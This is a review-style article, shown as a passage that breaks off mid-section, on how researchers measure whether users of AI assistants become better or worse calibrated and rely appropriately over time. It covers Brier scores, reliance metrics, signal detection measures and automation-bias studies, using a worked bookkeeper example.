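# Measuring whether an AI assistant leaves its users better or worse calibrated over time

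## What is a well-calibrated user?

Psychologists use the word calibration for the match between how likely a person thinks something is to be right and how often it is right. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators have applied the idea to machines since the 1980s. It also applies to AI assistants, whose wrong answers often read as smoothly as their right ones, so people who use an assistant for months have to work out when to believe it. They may get better at this with practice, but they may also stop checking, pick up false beliefs, or lose track of what they can still do without help. To find out whether an assistant leaves its users better or worse calibrated, researchers have to measure the users' calibration over time.

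Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant about a hundred questions a month from January to June, on tax rules, spreadsheet formulas and the wording of letters to clients. By June she works faster and checks less. She may have learned which answers need checking, or she may have grown careless. Her speed and the number of questions she asks would look the same in either case. To tell which had happened, an observer would need to know whether she expected each answer to be right and whether it was.

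### Calibration and the Brier score

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, gives an example of perfect calibration in which a person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements is right in about 70% of them. Suppose the bookkeeper writes down how likely she thinks each answer is to be right before she looks anything up, and an accountant later marks all the answers. These are invented results for two months, with a hundred answers in each.

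| Her stated confidence | Answers in the month | Share correct, January | Share correct, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 20 | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 40 | 70% | 90% |

The assistant was right 70 times out of 100 in both months, and her average confidence was 70% in both. In January, though, the answers she felt sure of were no better than the ones she doubted. By June her confidence at each level matches the record. (Forty answers is a small sample. If the true share correct were 70%, chance alone could move the observed share by about fourteen points in either direction.)

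The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, puts one number on this. Write her confidence in an answer as *p*, between 0 and 1, and the outcome as *o*, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the answers, and lower is better. An answer she rated at 90% adds 0.01 if it was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. For January the sum runs as follows:

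- 90% row: 28 right and 12 wrong, so 28 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 = 10.0
- 70% row: 14 right and 6 wrong, so 14 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49 = 4.2
- 50% row: every answer adds 0.25 whatever happens, so 40 × 0.25 = 10.0

The total is 24.2, and dividing by 100 answers gives 0.242. The same sum for June gives 0.178.

If she had said 70% for every answer, her Brier score would have been 0.21 in both months. She would have been perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the answers were right, but she would have had no idea which ones to check. The Brier score therefore mixes calibration with discrimination, which is how well a person separates correct from incorrect output.

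### What the user is calibrated about

The bookkeeper's percentages measure her calibration about the assistant, which is how closely her estimate of its accuracy on a kind of task matches its actual accuracy. The kind of task matters because the same assistant may almost always be right about spreadsheet formulas and far less often about a recent change to payroll tax.

A well-calibrated user also estimates her own performance accurately, both with and without the assistant. Her estimate can be wrong even when her work improves. Koch reports an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used a language model to help solve logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than the usual baseline but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Such errors also affect whether users take the assistant's advice, because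 that decision involves comparing their own ability with the assistant's. In a study of 249 people that Koch also cites, those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted.

A user can also be well or badly calibrated about the subject matter itself, in her case tax and accounts. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, counts inaccurate beliefs about reality as one way an assistant can disempower a person. The paper gives the example of someone who is deciding whether to support a development that would clear some land, and who comes to believe, after using an assistant, that a forest with endangered species is degraded scrubland. That person may have no view about how accurate the assistant is.

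A user can do well on one of these and badly on another. The bookkeeper may know exactly how often the assistant errs on payroll and still believe two or three false rules it gave her in February. Or she may have learned a good deal of tax law from an assistant she underrates. Researchers who measure only one of the three therefore can't infer the other two from it.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

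Most of the vocabulary for what users do with such beliefs comes from older research on automation. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of using what the machine provides. They adopt a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action as circumstances allow.

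How much people trust a system does not always determine whether they use it. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that a person may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

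In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance can fail. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In writing on AI, accepting incorrect output is usually called over-reliance, and rejecting correct output is called under-reliance.

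Appropriate reliance avoids both. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition from Schemmer and colleagues that requires users to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act accordingly. A bookkeeper who suspects that a payroll answer is wrong but sends it to the client anyway has done only the first.

Lee and See add three terms for describing how well trust matches a machine's capability. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. A user who says 70% to everything has no resolution. Functional specificity means that the person trusts particular functions rather than the system as a whole, and temporal specificity means that their trust changes as capability changes over time.

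### More use is not over-reliance

None of these definitions depends on how much a person uses the assistant. Suppose the bookkeeper asked 50 questions in her first month and accepted every answer, including 15 wrong ones. In her last month she asked 200 questions, and the assistant got 20 wrong. She caught 12 of those errors and accepted 8. Her use quadrupled, while the number of errors she accepted fell by almost half. Another user might ask less each month and accept a growing share of the errors.

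A high acceptance rate alone is no better as evidence. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial work, reports that researchers have not agreed on a correct rate and lists tests they use instead. Under one test, reliance may count as excessive when people accept a larger share of answers than the system gets right. The bookkeeper would fail this test if she accepted 80 answers in a month when 70 were right. Under another, reliance may count as excessive when people accept incorrect suggestions more often than correct ones. A stricter test also considers what the person would have decided alone. All of these tests require ground truth, an independent record of which answers were correct.

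Emotional support has no such record, and it is where people are most tempted to count hours. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which deals with AI companions, rejects a threshold based on intensity because someone would have to decide how much support from an AI is too much. It instead looks in the conversations for signs that the reliance has become compulsive, has crowded out other people, or has reduced the user's autonomy.

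### Three hard cases

In January the bookkeeper could reconcile nine in ten accounts correctly on her own. By June she can reconcile only six in ten, and she knows it. This is deskilling, a decline in unassisted performance caused by using the assistant, but she is as well calibrated about her own ability as before. Whether she is worse off is a separate question. Sharma and colleagues think losing a skill need not disempower anyone, and give the example of a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, are more concerned. They consider slower mental arithmetic acceptable because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models are not yet that reliable, and the abilities at stake, such as critical reasoning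 and judgement, support many others.

The GPS comparison has another problem. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), point out that people can verify an AI's recommendation only if they know enough about the task to recognise a good solution. If the bookkeeper has lost the skill she used to spot bad reconciliations, she may know that she has declined and still be unable to tell when the assistant is wrong. A study would have to report skill and calibration separately, since a user can lose one and keep the other.

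Suppose the assistant is right 99% of the time and a user accepts everything it says. If she also believes it is right 99% of the time, her calibration about it is perfect. But she doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers, so out of a thousand answers she accepts all ten wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis say that such a user is merely complying with the system, however good the results. Fok and Weld would consider her alternatives. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and argue that following the AI is appropriate even when it turns out to be wrong.

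The harm done by an unnoticed error should matter too. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who checks drafts. Let *κ* be the average number of minutes it takes to find an existing error, *R* the minutes needed to repair it, and *c* the minutes lost later if it is missed. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above *κ* / (*c* − *R*). With Lijo's example values of 5, 10 and 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%. If the assistant errs 1% of the time, just above that threshold, the worker should spend about fifty seconds checking each answer under the model. That rises to about twelve minutes if a missed error wastes 6,000 minutes, and falls to zero if it wastes only 100. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how people find errors, and Lijo has no data on human workers to test them against.

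They also assume that she knows the error rate, which is the weak point of the case. Lijo calculates that a worker must check 352 consecutive drafts and find no errors to establish, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.85%. An overall rate can also hide clusters of errors. The ten errors in a thousand answers might all fall among twenty questions about payroll tax, where the assistant would be wrong half the time. The charge of mere compliance therefore seems right for a user who never checked, but it is hard to defend against one who checked several hundred answers, found out where the errors were, and then stopped checking the rest.

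In the last case, the user's calibration changes because the assistant does. The bookkeeper has correctly judged for months that payroll answers are right 70% of the time. In April the assistant's developer replaces the model, and accuracy on payroll rises to 95%. Her estimate is now 25 points too low, but her Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.11 because more of the answers are right. If accuracy had instead fallen to 45%, her estimate would have been 25 points too high and her score would have worsened to 0.31. Anyone who compares scores across an update without also checking the assistant's accuracy will credit or blame the user for the developer's change.

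By the definition, her calibration has worsened in both versions, although her estimate was reasonable given the evidence she had. She now needs trust that changes when the assistant's capability changes, for which the nearest term is Lee and See's "temporal specificity". That takes new evidence, and if she stopped checking in March, even for good reasons, she has no way of noticing what happened in April.

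### The dispute over the standard

Once estimates and outcomes are on record, calibration is a matter of fact, but whether a given act of reliance was a mistake is more contested. In much of the experimental literature, a user who accepted a wrong answer over-relied. This outcome standard is attractive because anyone with ground truth can count such cases. Fok and Weld object that it makes good judgement depend on luck. If an AI gives the same forecast for two loan applications with identical details, and one borrower repays while the other defaults, then by the outcome standard it was appropriate to follow the forecast in the first case and inappropriate in the second. They would instead ask whether the AI was *expected* to do better than the person.

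Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also find a contradiction in judging reliance by outcomes. When a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who score the same experiments by outcome find that most of the loss came from accepting the AI's wrong answers, which counts as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. Someone over-relies if, when their own judgement differs from the AI's, they side with the AI more often than that decision-maker would.

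Another standard counts users as over-relying only if they could have caught the error. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a programmer who accepts code with security holes despite having the information or expertise to act differently. This standard fits ordinary ideas of blame, and it excuses novices who had no means of knowing. But if it is used to measure change over time, a user who loses the ability to catch errors would no longer count as over-relying. Anyone who adopts it therefore has to use the user's ability at the start as the point of comparison.

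Others let the user judge. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's assistant should behave, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. It distinguishes a user who wants a working script, and may not want to learn to write one, from a user who has said they want to improve. This standard handles the lost skill better than the others do, because the bookkeeper who knows what she has given up can decide whether she minds. But approval at the moment of use is not the same as endorsement on reflection. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The standard also depends on users being well calibrated about themselves, since a user who wrongly believes that her skills are intact may endorse reliance she would reject if she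 saw her own test results.

The user is also not always the one harmed by the errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much to delegate to an AI and how carefully to check it. In its worked example, a failure means a loss of 6 units for the worker and 12 for the institution. A fully rational worker with accurate beliefs can then check less than the institution needs, and the work can become worth less to the institution than it was before the AI arrived. The bookkeeper might look back on her six months and approve of every shortcut, and she might be right given her own interests, even though her clients would have wanted her to check more.

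## How is appropriate reliance scored?

Much of the research on AI advice applies the outcome standard, but most researchers who use it also want to know what the person would have answered alone. To find out, they have each participant answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. This two-step protocol comes from older research on advice between people, where a "judge" makes the decision after hearing from an "advisor".

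In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue that a person's first answer, given before seeing the advice, matters for deciding who is responsible for a mistake. If a doctor misses a cancer after seeing incorrect advice, we can't tell from her final answer alone whether the advice changed her mind or she would have missed it anyway.

In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, a participant gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise both. Half of the participants also saw which words had most influenced the verdict. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was wrong about half of them, which gave them plenty of errors to study.

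Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice could change how they treat it. Fogliato and colleagues tested for this effect in an experiment where participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction straight away, and others had to commit to their own first. According to Guo and colleagues, the two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy.

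Another problem is that after months of use, a person's first answer may already reflect what they have picked up from the assistant. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people use an AI tool to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. They noticed during the project that repeated contact with the tool could influence the first answers as well as the final ones.

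### The eight combinations

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Suppose the bookkeeper answers 200 yes-or-no questions about payroll tax under this protocol. Her first answer is right 120 times, and the assistant's advice is right 160 times. The table gives invented counts for each combination and the names researchers use. Raees and Papangelis sort these names into three views, which are traditional, appropriateness and dominance.

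| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Count | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
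| Wrong | Right | Right | 45 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 100 | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

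Under the traditional view, only the advice and the final answer matter. The bookkeeper therefore counts as over-relying in the 20 cases where she and the assistant were both wrong from the start, although she would have made the same mistakes alone. She also gets credit for 100 cases of appropriate reliance, even if she never read the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues, who proposed the appropriateness view, leave out every case in which the first answer matches the advice. If the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. That leaves the bookkeeper's 80 disagreements to score. Multiple-choice questions are harder to score because a user and an AI can give different wrong answers. If the user then switches to the AI's answer, she has relied on the AI, but the case falls outside the four outcomes that Schemmer and colleagues score.

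The dominance view comes from Cabitza and colleagues, who wanted to know whether an AI's influence on a decision helps or harms. Its terms can mislead. When the bookkeeper gives up a wrong answer to follow correct advice, for example, this counts as "beneficial over-reliance", even though she did what she should. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a paper in the same tradition, lists "correct adherence" as another name for it.

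They also ask users how confident they are before and after the advice, which lets them score some of the cases that Schemmer and colleagues discard. They count a case as appropriate reliance if the user and the AI are both right and the user becomes more confident, or if both are wrong and the user becomes less confident. This includes advice that strengthens or weakens a belief without changing the answer. But an expert who was already certain of a right answer cannot become more confident, so she scores worse than a user who was unsure.

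### The formulas

The most common scores are simple fractions of these counts.

| Score | Formula | Bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all answers | 177/200 = 0.885 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice ÷ initial disagreements | 57/80 = 0.71 |
| Over-reliance | Incorrect advice accepted ÷ all incorrect advice | 32/40 = 0.80 |
| Under-reliance | Correct advice rejected ÷ all correct advice | 15/160 = 0.09 |
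| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to correct advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice | 45/60 = 0.75 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and incorrect advice | 8/20 = 0.40 |

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is |final − first| / |advice − first|. If the bookkeeper estimates a tax bill at £4,000, the assistant suggests £5,000, and she settles on £4,700, the weight is 700/1,000 = 0.7.

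Agreement fraction, switch fraction and weight of advice measure reliance but not whether it was appropriate, since none of them depends on whether the advice was right. Agreement fraction is the weakest, because people often agree with an AI by coincidence. Campagner and colleagues found agreement as high as 81% across four medical studies, but the radiologists in one of the studies kept wrong answers far more often than they switched to correct advice.

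RAIR and RSR do take correctness into account. In 60 of the bookkeeper's disagreements she was wrong and the advice was right. She switched in 45 of them, so her RAIR is 0.75. In the other 20 she was right and the advice was wrong. She kept her answer in only 8, so her RSR is 0.40. (With 20 cases, chance alone could move that figure by about 21 points in either direction.)

Researchers define over-reliance in different ways. The formula in the table divides by all cases of incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis count only the right answers that a user changed to wrong ones, and divide by all initial disagreements. By their formula, the bookkeeper's over-reliance is 12/80, or 15%, compared with 80% in the table. Readers therefore have to check the denominators before comparing two studies.

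Some researchers want one number in place of RAIR and RSR. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the protocol to advice from language models and divides the rate of switching to correct advice by the rate of switching to incorrect advice. The bookkeeper's ratio is 0.75/0.60 = 1.25. Someone who switched to 5% of correct advice and 4% of incorrect advice would have the same ratio but get almost no benefit from the assistant.

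Campagner and colleagues object to RAIR and RSR because each uses only some of the cases, which widens the margin of error. They replace RSR with an odds ratio. If *a* is the number of right answers the user gave up for incorrect advice, *b* is the number she kept, and *N* is the number of all cases, the score is *a*/(*N* − *a*) × (*N* − *b*)/*b*. A value above 1 means that incorrect advice misled her more often than she resisted it. For the bookkeeper, the score is 12/188 × 192/8 = 1.53. But it is still based on the same 20 cases. If she answered 2,000 more questions on which she and the assistant agreed, the score would fall only to 1.50, and nobody would learn more about how she handles incorrect advice.

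### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

RAIR and RSR can both change just because a user has become more or less willing to take advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates this acceptance threshold from discrimination. Let *H* be the share of correct output that a user accepts and *F* the share of incorrect output. Then:

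- discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- acceptance threshold: *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

Here *z* turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A user who accepts correct and incorrect output at the same rate has a *d′* of 0. A negative *c* means she accepts output readily, and a positive *c* means she is reluctant to accept it.

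Among disagreements, *H* equals RAIR and *F* equals 1 − RSR. The bookkeeper's *d′* is therefore *z*(0.75) − *z*(0.60) = 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42, and her *c* is −0.46. For a *d′* of 0.42, the theory predicts that if she saw one correct and one incorrect piece of advice side by side, she would pick the correct one about 62% of the time.

Suppose she takes a second test with the same mix of cases. The table compares her first result with two possible second results, one if she has become warier and one if she has become more discerning.

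| | First test | Warier | More discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice, out of 60 | 45 | 34 | 51 |
| Kept right answer, out of 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| RAIR | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| *d′* | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.29 |
| *c* | −0.46 | 0.04 | −0.39 |
| Right final answers, out of 200 | 153 | 146 | 163 |

Her RSR rises from 0.40 to 0.60 in both outcomes, so a researcher who looked only at over-reliance would report the same improvement for each. But the warier bookkeeper is no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. She rejects more of both and ends up with seven fewer right answers than before. The ratio from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* would also be misleading here, since it rises from 1.25 to 1.42. Only the more discerning bookkeeper gets more right answers than the assistant's 160.

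Calculating *d′* changes the interpretation of the hotel-review experiment. Explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change well within chance. The group without explanations had a high RSR because its members seldom switched at all. They switched to about 30% of the correct advice and 28% of the incorrect advice. On those averages *d′* is about 0.04, or almost no discrimination, although Schemmer and colleagues took the group's high RSR as a sign that people could recognise incorrect advice. With explanations *d′* is about 0.23, which is better but still low.

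Other experiments with explanations also show shifts in the threshold. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed out features of the case, and to a lower RSR than no explanation. People who simply accept more advice would produce this pattern, though the margins of error were wide.

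*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined its sources into one piece of advice and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each. Participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the gain came from cases where the advice was correct. The researchers tested for a difference in how explanations affected acceptance of correct and incorrect advice, and found no evidence of one.

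These measures need a lot of data. With 80 disagreements, the 95% interval around the bookkeeper's *d′* of 0.42 runs from about −0.2 to 1.1, so her first test does not rule out guessing. If a user accepts everything, *H* and *F* are both 1 and *z* is infinite, so *d′* can't be calculated. Analysts usually correct for this by adding a fraction of a case to each count, but the data still contain no evidence about what that user can detect.

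### Loss from relying too much and loss from choosing badly

Signal detection theory describes how a user sorts advice, but it does not show how much her mistakes cost. Guo and colleagues measure that cost against what an ideally rational decision-maker would have achieved. Counting one point for each right answer, the bookkeeper's first test gives these quantities:

- The baseline, *R*₀, is the better of two fixed policies, always following the assistant or never following it. Always following it gives 160 points.
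- The benchmark, *R*, is the best score that anyone could reach by choosing between her answer and the assistant's in each case. If the right choice is always knowable, this is 180, since both were wrong in 20 cases.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, *R*ᵐ, is the best score for someone who sides with the assistant exactly as often as she did, in 57 of the 80 disagreements. If all 57 were cases where the assistant was right, the score would be 177.
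- Her actual score, *B*, is 153.

She fell 27 points short of the benchmark. Of these, *R* − *R*ᵐ = 3 came from relying on the assistant the wrong number of times, and *R*ᵐ − *B* = 24 came from relying on it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by *R* − *R*₀, the most that she and the assistant could have gained by working together, which here is 20. That gives a reliance loss of 0.15 and a discrimination loss of 1.20. (The total is above 1 because she did worse than the baseline.)

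She sided with the assistant in 71% of disagreements, and the ideal was 75%, so by this definition she slightly *under*-relied on it, even though she accepted 80% of its incorrect advice. Telling her to trust the assistant less would have made things worse.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed the over-reliance but found that it lowered performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from people accepting the AI's advice in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations to help people see where the AI is likely to fail.

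They also reanalysed an earlier hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, and found that the AI was so much more accurate than people that even a rational decision-maker would have gained only slightly from having the human answers as well. In a task like that, poor results from people working with an AI are weak evidence about their judgement.

Discrimination loss can change even when *d′* does not. The warier bookkeeper has the same *d′* as before, but her discrimination loss falls from 24 points to 16 because she follows the assistant less often and so follows fewer of its errors. Her reliance loss rises from 3 points to 18. A researcher should use *d′* to check whether her judgement has changed and the losses to measure how much her mistakes harm her performance.

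The benchmark is the hardest part of this method to defend. The 180 points assume that something in each question could have shown the bookkeeper whether to switch. If nothing distinguished the assistant's errors from its correct answers, her best policy would have been to follow it every time, and the benchmark would be 160, the same as the baseline. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a high and a low estimate. For the low one, they group similar cases and let the ideal decision-maker choose only one policy for each group.

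Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues leave out half of appropriate reliance, the rejection of incorrect advice. This is true of the reliance level, which is only a rate, but the discrimination loss includes the points a user loses by accepting incorrect advice.

### Which scores do researchers use?

Raees and Papangelis searched for peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and kept 22 of 729 search results. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen over-reliance, ten RAIR and nine RSR. Only eight reported under-reliance, so in many of the experiments, users who had only become warier of the AI could be scored as relying on it better. The change being tested improved reliance in seven experiments, worsened it in five and had no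 clear effect in six. Some of this variation may come from the use of so many different scores.

Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly online crowd workers, and in about ten the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. Most scored a single session, and Raees and Papangelis found little work on how reliance changes over time or on whether people lose skills. The same scores can be calculated for a bookkeeper using AI at work, but the typical values from these experiments are a poor guide to hers. She can draw on her training, her clients' files and her memory of last month's mistakes, while a crowd worker who has never thought about fake hotel reviews has few ways to catch an AI's errors.

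### Scoring open-ended chat

The few studies of reliance on language models have mostly asked people to judge whether statements are true or false, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. Ordinary use is much less clear-cut. When the bookkeeper asks an assistant for a letter to a client, she has no first draft to compare it with. The letter may state the tax rule correctly and get the deadline wrong. She may then revise it with the assistant five times, until it is unclear which of them any given sentence came from.

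| Score | Needs a first answer | Needs ground truth | Use in open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | No | No | Only for questions with a definite answer |
| Switch fraction | Yes | No | Only when the user states an answer first |
| Weight of advice | Yes | No | Only for numerical estimates |
| RAIR and RSR | Yes | Yes | Only in tests that ask for an answer first |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Yes | Yes | Only in such tests |
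| Over-reliance, under-reliance, *d′* and *c* | No | Yes | Any claim that someone can check and the user can visibly accept |

The scores in the last row are the most usable with chat data, which has no first answers. An accountant could take a sample of the assistant's letters, mark each factual claim as right or wrong, and see which claims the bookkeeper left in. Without her first answers, however, the accountant couldn't tell claims she accepted on the assistant's word from those she already agreed with. If the accountant had scored all 200 payroll questions this way, *d′* would have been 0.48, close to the 0.42 for disagreements alone, but *c* would have been −1.08 instead of −0.46. The bookkeeper would have seemed far more compliant than she is when she and the assistant disagree. Figures from chat therefore can't be compared with those from two-step tests.

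For longer texts, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the output a user keeps, for example by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. They also propose tracking how this changes over a conversation, since an early suggestion may shape everything after it. These methods measure only reliance, not whether it is appropriate. Edit distance is zero for any letter sent unedited, whether the letter is perfect or gives the wrong deadline.

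Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest recording whether users click on sources and ask follow-up questions. Heavy reliance with little checking may be a sign of over-reliance even when the answers happen to be right. This measure gets closer to what the user knew at the time, but a low rate of checking is ambiguous in the same way as a high rate of acceptance. Suppose 40 of 200 answers are wrong, and two users each open the sources for 20 answers. The first picks at random and checks about four of the wrong answers, while the second checks 15 of them and so has a good idea of where the assistant fails. To tell these users apart, a researcher has to compare how often they check wrong answers with how often they check right ones, which again requires knowing which answers are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues propose controlled studies in which the researchers know this because they planted the errors.

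Asking users how much they rely on the assistant is easier but much less accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, and accounted for about 18% of the variation. Asking users about their own performance is more useful, because researchers can check the answers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) has participants estimate how many questions they got right, then subtracts the true number. If the bookkeeper guessed 170 after her first test, she overestimated her score by 17. This difference measures how well calibrated users are about their own performance, and researchers can calculate it without first answers.

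*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that requests for personal or moral advice may have no single correct answer, in which case none of these formulas can be used. Sometimes a judge can still say which of two answers is better, so *To Rely or Not to Rely?* treats advice as worth taking if it improves on the person's first answer. When answers can't be compared this way either, Ibrahim and colleagues would look at outcomes, such as whether users achieved their goal or how they felt days or weeks later. They define over-reliance as relying on the assistant and missing the desired outcome, and under-reliance as missing an outcome that was possible only with the assistant.

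Luck is again a problem under these definitions, because good advice about a job or a marriage can still end badly. To identify under-reliance, a researcher would also have to know what would have happened if the user had followed the advice. One person's conversation records can't show that, but comparing randomly assigned groups could show whether access to the assistant improved outcomes on average.

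## What do automation-bias studies show?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job takes away the practice its human supervisor needs. Engineers give the routine work to a machine and keep a person to watch it and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and machines tend to fail in the unusual situations that demand the most skill. Bainbridge pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand and still drew on that experience, which their successors would lack. She also doubted that anyone could monitor a machine well for long, because vigilance experiments had found that attention fades within about half an hour when little happens.

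Most later researchers have studied whether people notice when a machine is wrong. A few have studied how well people work without the machine after getting used to it.

### Flight simulators and early medical systems

Automation bias is the tendency to miss what an automated aid fails to flag (errors of omission) or to follow the aid despite contrary evidence (errors of commission). In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick looked for both by having 80 students fly a simple simulator. Some had only the gauges, which were always accurate. Others also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with the gauges alone. Students with the computer also followed about two-thirds of the recommendations that the gauges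 contradicted.

Professional pilots also show automation bias. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that came with no alert. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the other instruments looked normal. About two-thirds of them later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. Users' later explanations of why they accepted an assistant's answer may therefore be unreliable.

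In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed such errors to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks spend less time checking one that a machine seems to be handling well. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants did two tasks by hand while automation monitored an engine. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. When they had nothing else to do, they caught nearly all of them. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are as vulnerable as novices and that instructions to be careful do not reliably help. In their model, people also check less after each period without trouble.

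In medicine, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies in *Automation Bias: A Systematic Review* (2012). They estimated that users were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision when a decision-support system gave them incorrect advice than when they had no system (95% interval 11% to 44%). In studies that recorded answers before and after the advice, clinicians changed a correct decision to an incorrect one in about 6–11% of cases. The systems still improved decisions overall in most of the studies.

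### Wrong advice from current systems

Chatbots can also mislead doctors who have been trained to evaluate AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included this training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations.

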